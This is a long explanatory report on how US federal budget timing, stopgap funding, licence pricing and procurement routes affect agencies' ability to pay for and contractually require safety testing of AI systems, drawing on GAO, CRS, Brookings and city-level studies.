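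An agency sends its budget request to OMB in September, about 13 months before the fiscal year starts. No statute sets the date, so OMB picks it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of the Office of Management and Budget in Budget Development*. For fiscal 2027, the deadline in OMB's *Section 25—Summary of Requirements* (2025) was 8 September 2025.

OMB's examiners review the request, and senior officials decide how much to allow. OMB then sends the agency the approved figure in a reply called passback, usually in late November. The Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process Timeline* explains that this figure may differ from the agency's request, and the agency can appeal.

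The president must send Congress a combined budget by the first Monday in February, which for fiscal 2027 was 2 February 2026. Scholtes (2026), in *Trump to send Congress his budget request April 3*, reported a planned date 60 days late. The budget is only a proposal. Congress provides the money, normally through 12 appropriations acts that each cover a group of agencies.

Once the president signs an act, OMB still has to release the money to agencies. An agency can then obligate it, or legally commit it, for instance by signing a contract. The agency pays the supplier as the work is done.

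### A testing duty that misses September

In an invented example, OMB issues a memorandum on 28 September 2026 requiring agencies to have an outside tester check each high-impact system every year. One benefits agency expects this to cost $2 million a year, but it sent OMB its fiscal 2028 budget request earlier that month.

| Step | Fiscal 2028 | Fiscal 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's request to OMB | September 2026, before the duty existed | September 2027 |
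| Passback | Late November 2026 | Late November 2027 |
| President's budget due | 1 February 2027 | 7 February 2028 |
| Fiscal year begins | 1 October 2027 | 1 October 2028 |

The agency therefore has to wait until its fiscal 2029 request to ask for the tester's fee, and the money would become available on 1 October 2028 at the earliest, 734 days after OMB issued the memorandum. If OMB had issued it in July 2026, the agency could have put the fee in its fiscal 2028 request and had the money a year sooner.

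The agency might avoid the wait by asking OMB to add the fee during the autumn review or on appeal after passback. The president can also amend the budget, and Congress can add money that nobody requested. But senior officials and lawmakers have little time for a $2 million item, so an agency can't count on any of these.

### Finding the money sooner

The simplest way to fund testing is from the programme's existing operating budget. If Congress gave the agency a lump sum for processing claims, testing the claims software will usually fall within that purpose. Spending $2 million on testing then leaves the agency $2 million less for everything else. If it saves that sum by employing fewer caseworkers, it may lose the people who review refused claims.

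The agency can also move funds from one use to another within the same appropriation account, which is called reprogramming. Moving money between accounts is a transfer and needs authority from Congress. Congress restricts reprogramming to keep control of how agencies spend. The annual act that funds GSA, for example, has long required the appropriations committees' approval before an agency reprograms funds to create a new programme, or to expand an existing one by more than $5 million or 10 percent, whichever is less. Under that rule, an agency would need approval to create its first testing programme, whatever the amount, but could add up to $1.2 million to an existing $12 million programme without approval.

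A working capital fund pools money for shared services and charges the offices that use them. A department could use one to employ a single testing team for all its bureaus, which would be cheaper than having each bureau hire its own. The Modernizing Government Technology Act of 2017 allowed large agencies to keep some money for technology projects in such funds for up to three years. However, a fund needs an opening balance, and the offices still pay its charges from their own budgets.

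The same act created the Technology Modernization Fund. Agencies can apply to it for money for technology projects, but they have to compete with one another, and the fund's future is uncertain. Congress extended it only to 11 December 2026, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

### Stopgap laws and new activities

Congress often fails to finish the appropriations acts by 1 October. It then passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies funded, usually at the previous year's level and with no money for new activities. President Trump signed the one for fiscal 2027 on 2 September 2026. Section 104 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* bars agencies from using the money to start or resume a project or activity that had no funding in fiscal 2026.

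The stopgap runs until 11 December 2026 unless full-year acts replace it sooner, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Section by Section*. The law firm Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) reports that the House had passed three of the 12 bills by 24 November and the Senate had passed none. OMB had begun planning for another stopgap by then, and Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) describes the exceptions OMB requested for a stopgap lasting until 31 March 2027. If Congress agrees to that date, agencies will spend half of fiscal 2027 under stopgap funding.

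The previous year was similar. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025) records a stopgap that covered nine of the 12 bills until 30 January 2026. If fiscal 2029 also began with six months of stopgap funding, the benefits agency might not get its testing money until April 2029, two and a half years after OMB issued the requirement.

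Whether a stopgap blocks safety tests depends on how Congress funds them. If last year's lump sum could have paid for tests, testing generally does not count as a new activity, even if the agency has never done any. A new testing programme with its own line in the budget would usually have to wait. An agency that wants to begin quickly should therefore add the tests to a programme that already has funding, although this makes it harder for outsiders to see how much the agency spends on testing.

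The Defense Department has less freedom. GovCon Wire reports that the department cannot start producing items that had no production funding in fiscal 2026 or earlier, or raise production rates beyond what its fiscal 2026 funds can sustain. The ban on new work also applies to individual programme elements, the smaller units into which the department divides its budget.

Congress can write exceptions for particular programmes. OMB's latest list includes $2 billion more for NASA's Artemis moon programme, $5 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence system and over $20 billion for submarines. A testing programme costing a few million dollars is unlikely to get its own exception beside items of that size.

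Stopgap laws also slow work that they permit. Agencies must take only the most limited funding action needed to keep projects going, according to Nonprofit Brief's *What the FY2027 CR Means for Your Federal Grants* (2026). Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* warns that a longer stopgap could delay solicitations and awards, and would overlap with work on the fiscal 2028 budget. An agency that planned to recompete its claims contract in January might exercise an option instead, which could postpone the safety requirements it meant to put in the new solicitation.

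### Money for building and money for running

Congress gives the Defense Department separate appropriations for development, procurement and operations. Development money is normally available for new commitments for two years, procurement money for three and operating money for one. Separate funding suits a truck, which engineers design before a factory builds it and soldiers drive it. It suits AI less well because developers may have to retrain a model many times while people are using it.

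Suppose tests show that a targeting model often fails to recognise vehicles in snow. The unit that uses the model can pay for those tests from operating funds, but retraining the model for a new environment may count as development. If the programme has already spent its development funds, months may pass before it can pay for a correction. Until then, commanders can stop using the model in snow, which requires no extra funding but leaves them without it in those conditions.

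Since fiscal 2021, Congress has let selected Defense software programmes pay for development, purchase and operation from one budget category. Their managers no longer have to decide whether retraining a model counts as an improvement or a repair, but lawmakers cannot see as easily how much money goes to new features and how much to keeping the system reliable. Congress could ask programmes to report testing costs separately without splitting the budget category again.

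Civilian agencies often face fewer of these legal divisions, but they can have the same problem. An office may get funding for a software project only until launch, with no money for tests in later years.

### The September rush

Most agencies cannot make new commitments with the year's operating money after 30 September. Managers hold some back during the year in case of an emergency, and in September they must spend what is left or lose it. They may also worry that Congress will cut their budget if they return money.

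Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, tested whether expiring budgets lead to poor purchases. In federal contract records from 2004 to 2009, they found that spending in the last week of the fiscal year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year, and made up almost 9 percent of annual contract spending.

To measure quality, they examined 686 major information technology projects worth about $130 billion. A federal website rated each one on its cost, its schedule and the judgment of the agency's chief information officer. Projects that began in the last week of the fiscal year had between 2.2 and 5.6 times the odds of a lower overall rating, depending on the statistical model.

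The researchers then looked at the Department of Justice, which can put unused money into an account for later technology projects. They found no fall in the quality of its year-end projects. This fits their explanation, because a manager who can keep the money has no reason to spend it on a poor project in September. Justice is one department with relatively few major projects, so this comparison is much weaker evidence than the surge across the whole government.

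The study did not measure safety, and its data come from before agencies bought LLMs. Still, a team that has three weeks to sign an AI contract is likely to skip a demonstration or copy its terms from an old purchase. A long stopgap budget makes this worse because it leaves less of the year to spend new money.

An agency can also use money left over at the end of a fiscal year, since one year's funds may generally pay for a service contract of up to 12 months that continues into the next. The benefits agency could hire its tester in September 2027 with leftover fiscal 2027 money and receive tests until September 2028, just before its fiscal 2029 money is due. It would need the solicitation ready by that summer, before the September 2027 hire.

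### What AI costs to run

Officials find it hard to request the right amount for AI because they do not know what it will cost. The Army wanted AI to improve targeting on the XM-30, an infantry combat vehicle. Officials told GAO that the Army received proposals with licence prices of around $300,000 per vehicle per year. One proposal would have cost more than $500 million a year on top of the price of the vehicles, or more than $10 billion over 20 years. The Army rejected it and is looking for cheaper licences.

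A more common mistake, according to Project Linchpin's officials, is to budget for training a model but not for the computing and cloud services needed to run it afterwards. An agency that discovers this after launch has to find the money quickly, and it can postpone tests more easily than it can postpone paying for computing.

#### The one-dollar licences

On 6 August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that each participating federal agency could use ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for $1. Anthropic made a similar $1 offer for Claude, and GSA (2025) announced a price of $0.47 per agency for Google's Gemini. By December, 43 agencies had signed up, according to Federal News Network. Laura Stanton of GSA said the prices let agencies try technology they might not otherwise have been able to afford.

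FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* reports that by May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, making AI tools available to about 3.4 million people. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar, had warned in March that the real costs would come later. She argued that staff would build their work around a product, and that agencies would lose bargaining power because switching would disrupt that work. She advised agencies to secure good terms before renewal.

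The three deals then diverged. Under its new agreement, which began on 1 October 2026, OpenAI charges by usage at a 50 percent discount, with no minimum order, according to GSA. OpenAI also waived a monthly fee of $15 per user, FedScoop reports. Anthropic began charging by usage at a 40 percent discount, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026). Google instead extended its $0.47 offer, according to FedScoop.

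Tillipman's warning was partly right. Two of the three suppliers replaced a nominal fee with a bill with no fixed limit, although the discounts suggest GSA kept some bargaining power. GSA also obtained some safety-related terms. It says the OpenAI agreement incorporates GSA's AI terms on safeguarding government data, but it announced the agreement before issuing the final AI clause, so those terms may differ from the final text.

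Agencies' budget requests for fiscal 2027 were due 33 days after GSA announced the first $1 deal, when agencies had little idea how much their staff would use ChatGPT or what it would cost a year later. The new prices took effect on the first day of fiscal 2027, while the stopgap held most programmes at the funding level of a year when ChatGPT had cost each agency $1. Unless agencies had set money aside, they now have to pay for ChatGPT from the same operating funds that could pay for tests.

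Analysts at Gartner and Forrester warn in FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that charges based on use are also hard to forecast. Forrester's Tracy Woo notes that a small group of heavy users can account for much of the bill. Suppose 9,500 employees each use $2 worth of AI a month and 500 use $100 worth each. The monthly bill is $69,000, and the heavy users account for 72 percent of it. If 500 of the light users become heavy users, the bill rises to $118,000 with no change in the number of employees.

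GSA nevertheless chose usage-based pricing for USAi because it expects most employees to use the service only a little, which makes this cheaper than buying everyone a licence. An agency can limit the risk of overspending with a monthly cap, and it should set aside money for tests before setting the cap. A few hundred short chatbot requests cost little, but testing an agent that works for hours on each task can be expensive.

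### Two theories of budget change

Political scientists disagree about incrementalism, the view that budgets mostly change in small steps. Aaron Wildavsky made the case for it in *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964). In his account, officials cannot compare every programme with every other each year, so they start from last year's amount, which he called the base, and argue about modest additions or cuts.

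Otto Davis, Michael Dempster and Wildavsky turned this into equations in 1966 and tested them on 56 non-defence agencies. In a simple version, an agency requests *b* times its last appropriation and Congress grants *a* times the request, so each year's appropriation is *a* × *b* times the previous year's. If *b* is 1.10 and *a* is 0.95, the budget grows by 4.5 percent a year. At that rate, a testing budget of $2 million would reach about $2.5 million after five years, but a budget of zero would stay at zero.

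According to the Congressional Research Service, the US Office of Management and Budget generally told agencies to request no more for fiscal 2019 than the previous year's budget had planned for them. Under such a ceiling, an agency can add a testing programme only by requesting less for other work.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones offered a rival account, punctuated equilibrium, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). Political leaders can attend to only a few subjects at once, so they leave the rest to specialists, who make little change. When a crisis or a new way of describing a problem draws leaders' attention to a subject, policy and spending can change abruptly.

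Jones and Baumgartner later tested the idea on US budget data from 1947 onwards. If yearly changes came from many small, independent pressures, they should roughly follow a bell curve. The actual changes had a taller peak and fatter tails, meaning that budgets usually barely changed, but large changes were more common than a bell curve would predict. Incrementalism therefore describes most years reasonably well but doesn't account for the large changes.

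For AI safety, incrementalism predicts that testing budgets will start small and grow slowly, and that programmes without a testing budget will tend not to get one. Punctuated equilibrium predicts long periods with little change, then a jump after a serious failure or a shift in political priorities. It also allows for sudden cuts when a new administration loses interest.

The federal AI commitments that Brookings counted rose more than tenfold between 2024 and 2026, and GAO reports that Congress recently appropriated about $1.7 billion for AI efforts. There appears to be no public data series on safety testing alone, so nobody can show whether spending on it rose at the same rate. The share spent on safety could even fall if sudden interest in AI leads agencies to buy systems faster than they hire testers.

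If incrementalism is right, a safety official should get even a small amount for testing into the base budget as early as possible. If punctuated equilibrium is right, the official should keep a costed plan ready for when leaders take an interest in safety. An agency can do both, and the plan costs little to prepare.

### Budgets that cover several years

The UK sets departments' spending limits for several years at a time in spending reviews, although Parliament still approves the money annually. The June 2025 review set limits for day-to-day spending up to 2028–29 and for capital spending up to 2029–30. A department can therefore plan three years of tests knowing roughly how much money it will have.

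A longer settlement does not necessarily bring new money sooner. The British government plans a spending review every two years, so a department that acquired a testing duty in July 2025 would have to find the money within its existing limits or wait for the 2027 review. The benefits agency in the US example faces a similar delay, but the British department at least knows its limits while it looks for savings.

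Long settlements also do not ensure that governments pay for upkeep. The *State of Digital Government Review*, which the UK government published in January 2025, named funding as one of the root causes of poor digital services. It found that the funding system favoured new programmes over operating and maintaining existing ones. It also estimated that 28 percent of central government's systems in 2024 were legacy systems, roughly those that are outdated and hard to maintain. Testing AI after launch is part of the upkeep that such a funding system neglects.

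In the United States, the Commission on Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution Reform proposed changes to defence budgeting in March 2024. Congress had created it to examine whether the Pentagon's budget process, which dates from the 1960s, was too slow. Several of its proposals would affect AI tests:

- Defense could carry up to 5 percent of its operating money into a second year;
- programmes could use one type of money for the whole life of a piece of software;
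- managers could move larger sums without asking Congress first;
- some new activities could start under a stopgap law if the appropriations committees already supported them.

The first proposal has the best evidence because it resembles the arrangement at the Justice Department. Under a 5 percent limit, a manager with a $100 million operating account could save $5 million for the next year instead of spending it in the last week of September. The main objection is that Congress uses yearly limits to control the executive branch, and money that agencies can keep or move is harder to supervise. The 5 percent limit keeps that risk small. The proposal on new activities would most help safety programmes that need their own budget line, but the stopgap for fiscal 2027 still contains a general ban on new starts.

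## Coordination between agencies

Even a US agency with money to test its AI relies on other parts of government for its instructions, many of its contract terms and some of its test methods. No single body takes a safety requirement from policy to a working system, so requirements can be lost when one body passes them to another.

### Who does what

| Body | Role in AI purchasing | How a safety requirement can get lost |
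|---|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | Instructs agencies through memoranda | Agencies read a vague term narrowly or update their own policies late |
| General Services Administration (GSA) | Negotiates shared contracts and prices | A shared contract omits a duty that one agency needs |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Develops test methods and voluntary guidance | No method suits the system, or the agency does not use it |
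| Buying agencies | Write requirements, sign contracts and run systems | Officials find a fault and do not record it |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) and inspectors general | Audit the results and recommend changes | The audit comes years after the purchase, and the agency can decline the advice |

OMB's requirements for high-impact AI can weaken when agencies apply them, because each agency judges for itself whether an AI output is a "principal basis" for a decision, which is part of the definition of high-impact. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 32 had lost their stricter classification and eight had gained it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

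The 2025 inventory also contains 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not, according to FedScoop. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that officials can find it very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision when a person also takes part. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision process. Her test is clearer, but it would cover many minor tools, such as a program that sorts documents for a caseworker.

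### GAO's review of 13 purchases

GAO's April 2026 review is the most detailed public account of how agencies buy AI. The auditors studied 13 acquisitions in depth: four at the Department of Defense, four at Homeland Security, three at Veterans Affairs (VA) and two at GSA. They read 44 contracts and agreements these agencies awarded between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed the officials involved. They also spoke to officials at the Department of Commerce, mainly about NIST's work for the whole government.

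GAO chose the 13 for variety, using public inventories, news reports and a classified list of more than 200 AI activities at the Defense Department. The sample therefore can't show how common a problem is across the government. All 44 agreements also predate M-25-22, OMB's April 2025 purchasing memorandum, so the problems agencies had with them can't show whether the memorandum helped.

The auditors grouped the difficulties into six areas:

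- access to technical experts;
- rights over data and intellectual property;
- slow purchasing procedures;
- defining requirements and contract terms;
- testing before and after award;
- prices and total cost.

Officials at all five agencies reported problems in every area. They agreed partly because GAO's auditors started with problems that most of the agencies had raised and then checked them with the rest, so a serious problem at only one or two agencies would not have made the list.

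The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) could not share its damage-assessment model's results with other federal and state bodies because it had not obtained the necessary data rights when it awarded the contract. At VA, officials buying software to help assess benefit claims found the department's standard security terms inadequate and began writing their own. They told GAO that standard wording for the whole government would help. Officials at all five agencies said they had been left to work out on their own how to buy AI.

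### Lessons that nobody recorded

In M-25-22, OMB told agencies to share what they learn about buying AI, including contract clauses, through an online repository that GSA was to develop. GAO found that Defense, Homeland Security, VA and GSA were not systematically collecting lessons to share, because their own policies did not require it.

GAO assessed policies in force in September 2025, three months before OMB's deadline for updating them. Homeland Security and GSA replied to GAO's draft in February 2026 and Defense in March, and none reported making the change, so the deadline does not explain the gap. Defense had also promised in June 2022 to develop a toolkit with standard clauses for testing and monitoring AI, which was still in development more than three years later.

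The clearest loss GAO reports is at VA, which retired its suicide-prevention tool, the SoKat Suicidal Ideation Engine. That may well have been the right decision, but officials told GAO that they had not documented what they learned.

VA has several other AI purchases related to suicide prevention. The teams behind them could have used a record of how many at-risk veterans the tool found that existing methods had missed, how many false alarms it raised, and at what price it would have been worthwhile. Without that record, another team could pay to discover the same limits. Good records matter particularly at VA, which reported 215 of the government's 445 high-impact AI uses for 2025 (Government Executive, 2026).

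A repository helps only if officials use it. NASA's inspector general found in 2012 that project managers rarely consulted or added to the agency's lessons-learned database, although NASA required them to. An agency could avoid this by building the repository into steps that officials already have to complete. For example, a contracting officer could require a one-page account of test results and failed contract terms before closing a contract, and a search of earlier accounts before issuing a solicitation.

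All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to start collecting lessons. In their letters to GAO, Homeland Security set a target of 31 July 2026 and VA a target of 1 August, while Defense and GSA gave no date. On 14 July, before either target date, GAO still listed all four recommendations as open, meaning it had not confirmed that the agencies had carried them out. There appears to be no later public status showing whether Homeland Security and VA met their targets. It is also unclear whether GSA has opened the repository.

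### How far agencies carried out earlier mandates

Well before M-25-22, agencies had trouble carrying out AI mandates. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Lawrence, Cui and Ho of Stanford divided two executive orders and the AI in Government Act of 2020 into 45 requirements. In October and November 2022, they searched for public evidence that the government had met each one.

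| Mandate | Carried out | Unclear | Not carried out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 order on AI leadership | 9 | 13 | 1 | 23 |
| 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government | 2 | 12 | 2 | 16 |
| AI in Government Act of 2020 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| All three | 12 (27%) | 26 (58%) | 7 (16%) | 45 |

The counts for each mandate are calculated from the percentages Lawrence and colleagues published. They write that 11 requirements were carried out, but only 12 fits both the 27 percent they report and the total of 45. Their summary table also appears to have two column headings swapped, since they write that the government met none of the Act's four requirements with deadlines. One of the four was that OMB issue guidance on buying AI.

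The 2019 order required agencies with relevant regulatory powers to publish plans for regulating AI. Researchers found that five of the 41 agencies it probably covered had published one. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section of its plan, while the Department of Health and Human Services identified 11 statutes that let it regulate AI.

The 2020 order required agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses. The researchers found no inventory entries for 168 of 220 agencies and sub-agencies, but some of these may have had no AI to report. Of the 49 that earlier research had found using AI, 23 (47 percent) had not published an inventory. Published inventories also had gaps. Homeland Security's inventory left out Customs and Border Protection's face-matching system for travellers, even though the system had a public website.

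Lawrence and colleagues mainly blame a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leaders, made worse by vague instructions. The 2019 order did not make clear which agencies had to publish plans. The researchers asked a member of the committee responsible for deciding this but got no answer. They also accept that, because President Trump signed the 2020 order after losing that year's election, agencies may have put less effort into rules they expected a new president to drop.

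The study's main limit is its reliance on public documents. If agencies had met all 26 unclear requirements without publishing evidence, the share carried out would be 84 percent instead of 27 percent. However, where the requirement was to publish something, as with the plans and inventories, a missing document is direct evidence of failure. The count also gives a minor report the same weight as a major policy, and there were few similar studies outside AI to compare the result with.

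Publication also proved fairly easy to improve. At least eight agencies posted an inventory or an explanation after the study came out in December 2022, though the timing does not prove that the study caused this. Posted inventories could still be poor. Of the 20 agencies' inventories that GAO checked for fiscal 2022, only five gave comprehensive information on every use.

#### Newer counts

*Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest later comparison. By 20 October 2024, 30 of 35 large agencies (86 percent) had published either a plan for complying with the Biden administration's AI memorandum or a statement that they did not use AI. The equivalent figure for the 2019 order's plans was 12 percent. Compliance improved, but probably by less than the difference between these figures, because the newer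 group consists only of large agencies, while the older one included smaller regulators.

The plans often included little detail on safety. Of the 42 agencies that filed one, 25 reported developing internal guidance on generative AI, but only 14 specified safeguards and nine explained how those safeguards would work. Wang and colleagues also found that 89 percent of publicly named chief AI officers already held another significant post, such as chief information officer. An official with two jobs may have more authority over purchasing but less time to check purchases.

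The Trump administration required new plans by 30 September 2025. A FedScoop reporter found roughly 20 of them, though not through a systematic count. The newest evidence on individual systems comes from Brookings, which found that more than 85 percent of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some required information about how agencies managed the risks. An agency may have run a test but left the field blank, so this figure can't be compared directly with Stanford's. Still, agencies seem to have become much better at publishing plans than at showing what they did about a particular system.

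### Central purchasing or agency discretion

Agencies that struggle to turn instructions into contract terms could have a central buyer do it for them. In March 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to take steps towards consolidating their purchasing in GSA. In July, OMB issued a memorandum on how to do this. The rewritten Federal Acquisition Regulation generally requires agencies to use government-wide contracts that OMB's procurement policy office has made mandatory.

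Central purchasing saves work because GSA's lawyers can settle a clause once, and small agencies get terms they might not have had the staff to draft. It also increases bargaining power, because a supplier that rejects GSA's testing clause may lose access to most of the government, not just one small agency.

The main danger of a shared clause is that a mistake in it reaches every agency that uses it. Suppose 40 agencies write their own incident-reporting clauses, and each clause has a 10 percent chance of failing to cover harmful wrong answers. On average, four agencies will have the gap. If GSA writes one clause for all 40 with the same chance of error, there is a 10 percent chance that every agency has the gap, and otherwise none do. The 72-hour reporting duty in GSA's own clause for language models, for example, probably does not cover wrong advice about benefits.

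Central purchasing is still the better choice if GSA makes fewer mistakes than the agencies would, or corrects them faster. GSA can offer new terms to thousands of suppliers through one mass modification, whereas 40 separate clauses would need 40 negotiations. But GSA can fix a gap in its terms only if it learns of the gap, which is another reason for agencies to record failures.

Shared terms can also fit a particular mission badly. For example, FEMA could not add testing after award to an order for its disaster-planning tool. In its July memorandum, OMB partly recognises the problem, describing consolidation as most suitable for simple purchases that are easy to standardise, do not depend on a particular mission and need little involvement from the agency. A chatbot for drafting emails fits that description, but software that helps decide veterans' benefit claims does not.

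A central buyer could also commit too much of the government to the wrong product. A senior GSA official told GAO that agencies should avoid buying the AI equivalents of AltaVista and Ask Jeeves, search engines that Google later overtook. GSA has reduced this risk by making agreements with several AI companies. But if agencies rely on the same few models, one bad update could affect many public services at once.

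The best division of work is probably for GSA to set the minimum terms that almost every buyer needs, such as notice of model changes and a right to test, and for agencies to add their own error limits and review duties for high-impact systems. An agency with specialist knowledge can also buy for several others. VA has managed the government's supply schedules for health care since 1960, under authority delegated by GSA, and a department with similar expertise could negotiate AI terms for benefits or law enforcement. There is little evidence yet on which arrangement produces safer systems. GAO concluded that it was too soon to tell which purchasing approaches would work best, and there appears to be no published evaluation of how the 2025 consolidation has affected safety terms.

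Local governments have tried sharing terms without a central buyer. The GovAI Coalition, which designed the AI FactSheet that many suppliers complete, also publishes a template agreement for buying AI. A city can attach the agreement to its own contract and change the wording to suit the purchase. This gives a small town a starting text, and suppliers that see the same terms repeatedly may need less time to review them. But each member still negotiates alone, so a large supplier can refuse a small town's terms without risking much business. There appears to be no public count of how many contracts use the template or how often suppliers strike out its safety terms.

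## How AI enters government without safety terms

A shared clause protects an agency only if the purchase goes through a process that adds it. AI also reaches public servants through purchasing cards, free trials and updates to software they already use. Most of these routes are legal, and governments created several of them for good reasons before vendors began selling them AI.

OMB's minimum practices for high-impact AI can still apply to a system that arrives this way, because they depend on how the agency uses the system, not what the agency paid for it. But the supplier has not agreed to any safety terms, and the officials who look for high-impact uses may not know that the agency has the system.

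### Small purchases, free tools and pilots

Governments let staff make small purchases with little review because a full competition can cost more than the goods. On 1 October 2025, the limit for US federal purchases made without competing quotes rose from $10,000 to $15,000, according to Centre Law Group's *Inflation Updates to FAR Thresholds*. The same adjustment, published in the Federal Register (2025), raised the limit for simplified purchasing procedures from $250,000 to $350,000.

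The price of an AI tool is a poor guide to its risk. At $20 per user per month, a $15,000 card purchase gives 62 people a chatbot for a year. OMB's purchasing memorandum covers contracts that follow a solicitation. Card purchases normally have no solicitation, so these users would probably have the chatbot on the supplier's standard terms.

Free tools may not count as purchases. An employee accepts the terms with a click, and the supplier may use whatever the employee types to improve its models. Companies also donate AI to governments. For example, Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing software, as Johnson, Silva and colleagues note in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025).

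Agencies run pilots to test whether a tool works before they commit to it, and OMB exempts small, certified pilots from its minimum practices. If staff come to depend on the tool, the agency may extend the pilot's terms instead of writing new ones.

### The maintenance software with a chatbot

Agencies generally want suppliers to update their software, since updates fix faults. An update can also add AI to a product that had none when the agency assessed it.

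AI can also come with a new purchase that nobody thought of as AI. GSA bought software to track the maintenance of buildings and equipment, and it included a customer-support chatbot. Officials told GAO that the supplier had offered the chatbot as an extra and that GSA had not required one. GAO reports no harm from it, but a buyer that never specified a chatbot has no agreed standard for its answers. If such a chatbot gave a technician the wrong steps for shutting down a boiler, the buyer would have to rely on the software's general terms.

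GAO notes that agencies can get upgrades faster when suppliers take the lead, but that leaving out AI terms raises the risk of unexpected costs and of model drift.

OMB exempts common commercial products with embedded AI from its purchasing memorandum. To decide whether a product qualifies, agencies consider whether it is widely available to the public and has substantial uses besides AI. A word processor that suggests text would probably be exempt, but one that people use mainly for its AI would not. The exemption saves agencies from reviewing products with minor AI features, such as spelling checkers. However, updates can turn an exempt product into one that people use mainly for its AI, without a new purchase that would prompt the agency to reconsider the exemption.

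### The emergency-planning tool

To meet its deadlines, FEMA bought a disaster-planning tool through an existing contract. The tool, Planning Assistance for Resilient Communities, used generative AI to help draft hazard mitigation plans, which set out how communities will reduce damage from floods, fires and other disasters. Officials told GAO that the contract limited the AI terms they could add, so they could not require the supplier to run tests after award to improve the planning features.

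This matters because a community may not discover a gap in its plan until a disaster happens. FEMA could still have compared the tool's drafts with expert-approved plans, but it could not have made the supplier do so. It might also have placed a short-term order while it prepared a contract with testing terms.

Homeland Security officials told GAO in February 2026 that FEMA had retired the tool. GAO does not say why, so the retirement is not evidence that the missing tests caused a failure.

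### Agreements outside the FAR and exempt uses

Other transaction agreements help attract companies that avoid ordinary federal contracts, but GAO has found that they risk reducing accountability and transparency. For its chatbot, NIPRGPT, the Air Force instead made a partnership intermediary agreement with the Wright Brothers Institute, through which it bought expert help with assessing technology. With either kind of agreement, the safety terms depend on the officials who draft it.

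A fast procurement process can also miss safety checks even when no exemption waives them. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) traces a hypothetical AI purchase and a conventional software purchase through the planning phase of the Defense Department's Software Acquisition Pathway, introduced to deliver software quickly. It found that the pathway lacked support for the particular demands of AI. Hypothetical cases can reveal such gaps but not how often they occur in real programmes.

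OMB's purchasing memorandum does not apply to intelligence agencies or to AI bought as a component of a national security system. Secrecy is one reason to treat these systems separately, and other rules may apply to them. But the exemption depends on the type of system, not on how dangerous it is, so it can cover AI that helps choose military targets.

OMB also exempts AI that a contractor uses incidentally. Without this exemption, a cleaning company that planned its shifts with AI might need AI terms in its contract. OMB expects contractors to increasingly use AI where agencies do not anticipate it, and tells agencies to decide whether a solicitation should require contractors to disclose such use. An agency that learns of such a use would still need another contract term to restrict it.

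### Interviews in seven US cities

Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They also read the purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates they could obtain. The cities came from all four US census regions, but the researchers found them through personal contacts, and large cities were overrepresented. The researchers did not interview suppliers or residents.

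#### Old rules and who gains power from them

Employees said that AI had to go through the same purchasing processes as everything else a city buys. Decades-old laws and habits shape these processes, which are meant to keep costs down and prevent corruption. In a full competition, a panel scores written proposals and the city then negotiates a contract. Reviewers typically ask whether software is secure and compatible with the city's other systems, but often don't ask whether an AI model works on cases like the city's own. Cities usually had to sign a contract before they could use a system, and after harms appeared, three employees regretted the terms they had negotiated.

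Many purchases did not go through competitive bidding. In one city, the technology department knew little about what other departments bought below a limit in the tens of thousands of dollars. Another city centrally reviewed anything involving a supplier, even donations. One employee believed their city had never bought AI, but colleagues said it had.

The route also determined who could reject a tool. One city council had adopted a policy requiring AI review, and the city's IT director turned down a supplier that called basic performance information proprietary. In another city, departments such as the police and schools could buy technology without consulting IT. The decision to adopt a cheap or free tool could fall to a single employee, often the one who wanted it. Suppliers also gained power because cities accepted their terms as written.

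#### The reforms they tried

Cities added questions from the GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet to their solicitations, and they added clauses from the coalition's template to their contracts. They usually chose only the parts that mattered most to them. These changes did not cover card purchases or gifts, and often not orders that "piggybacked" on another government's contract.

Three cities therefore set up a separate AI review, which could also cover free tools. Staff sorted requests by risk so they could focus on the serious ones, and one reviewer said a low-risk tool could get approval by the next day. One city built the review into a central purchasing system, which made its staff fairly confident of catching new AI. Most of the other cities had no such system.

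#### Three unsolved problems

Cities often knew much less about a product than its supplier did. One team bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of wrong answers. Other employees asked for performance figures but could not tell whether the results were good enough.

Cities also lacked bargaining power. Suppliers withheld information about how accurate their AI was for different groups of people, or refused to let cities opt out of new AI features. One city stopped paying for Zoom because of its AI notetaker, but six city employees said they struggled to disable AI in software their cities depended on.

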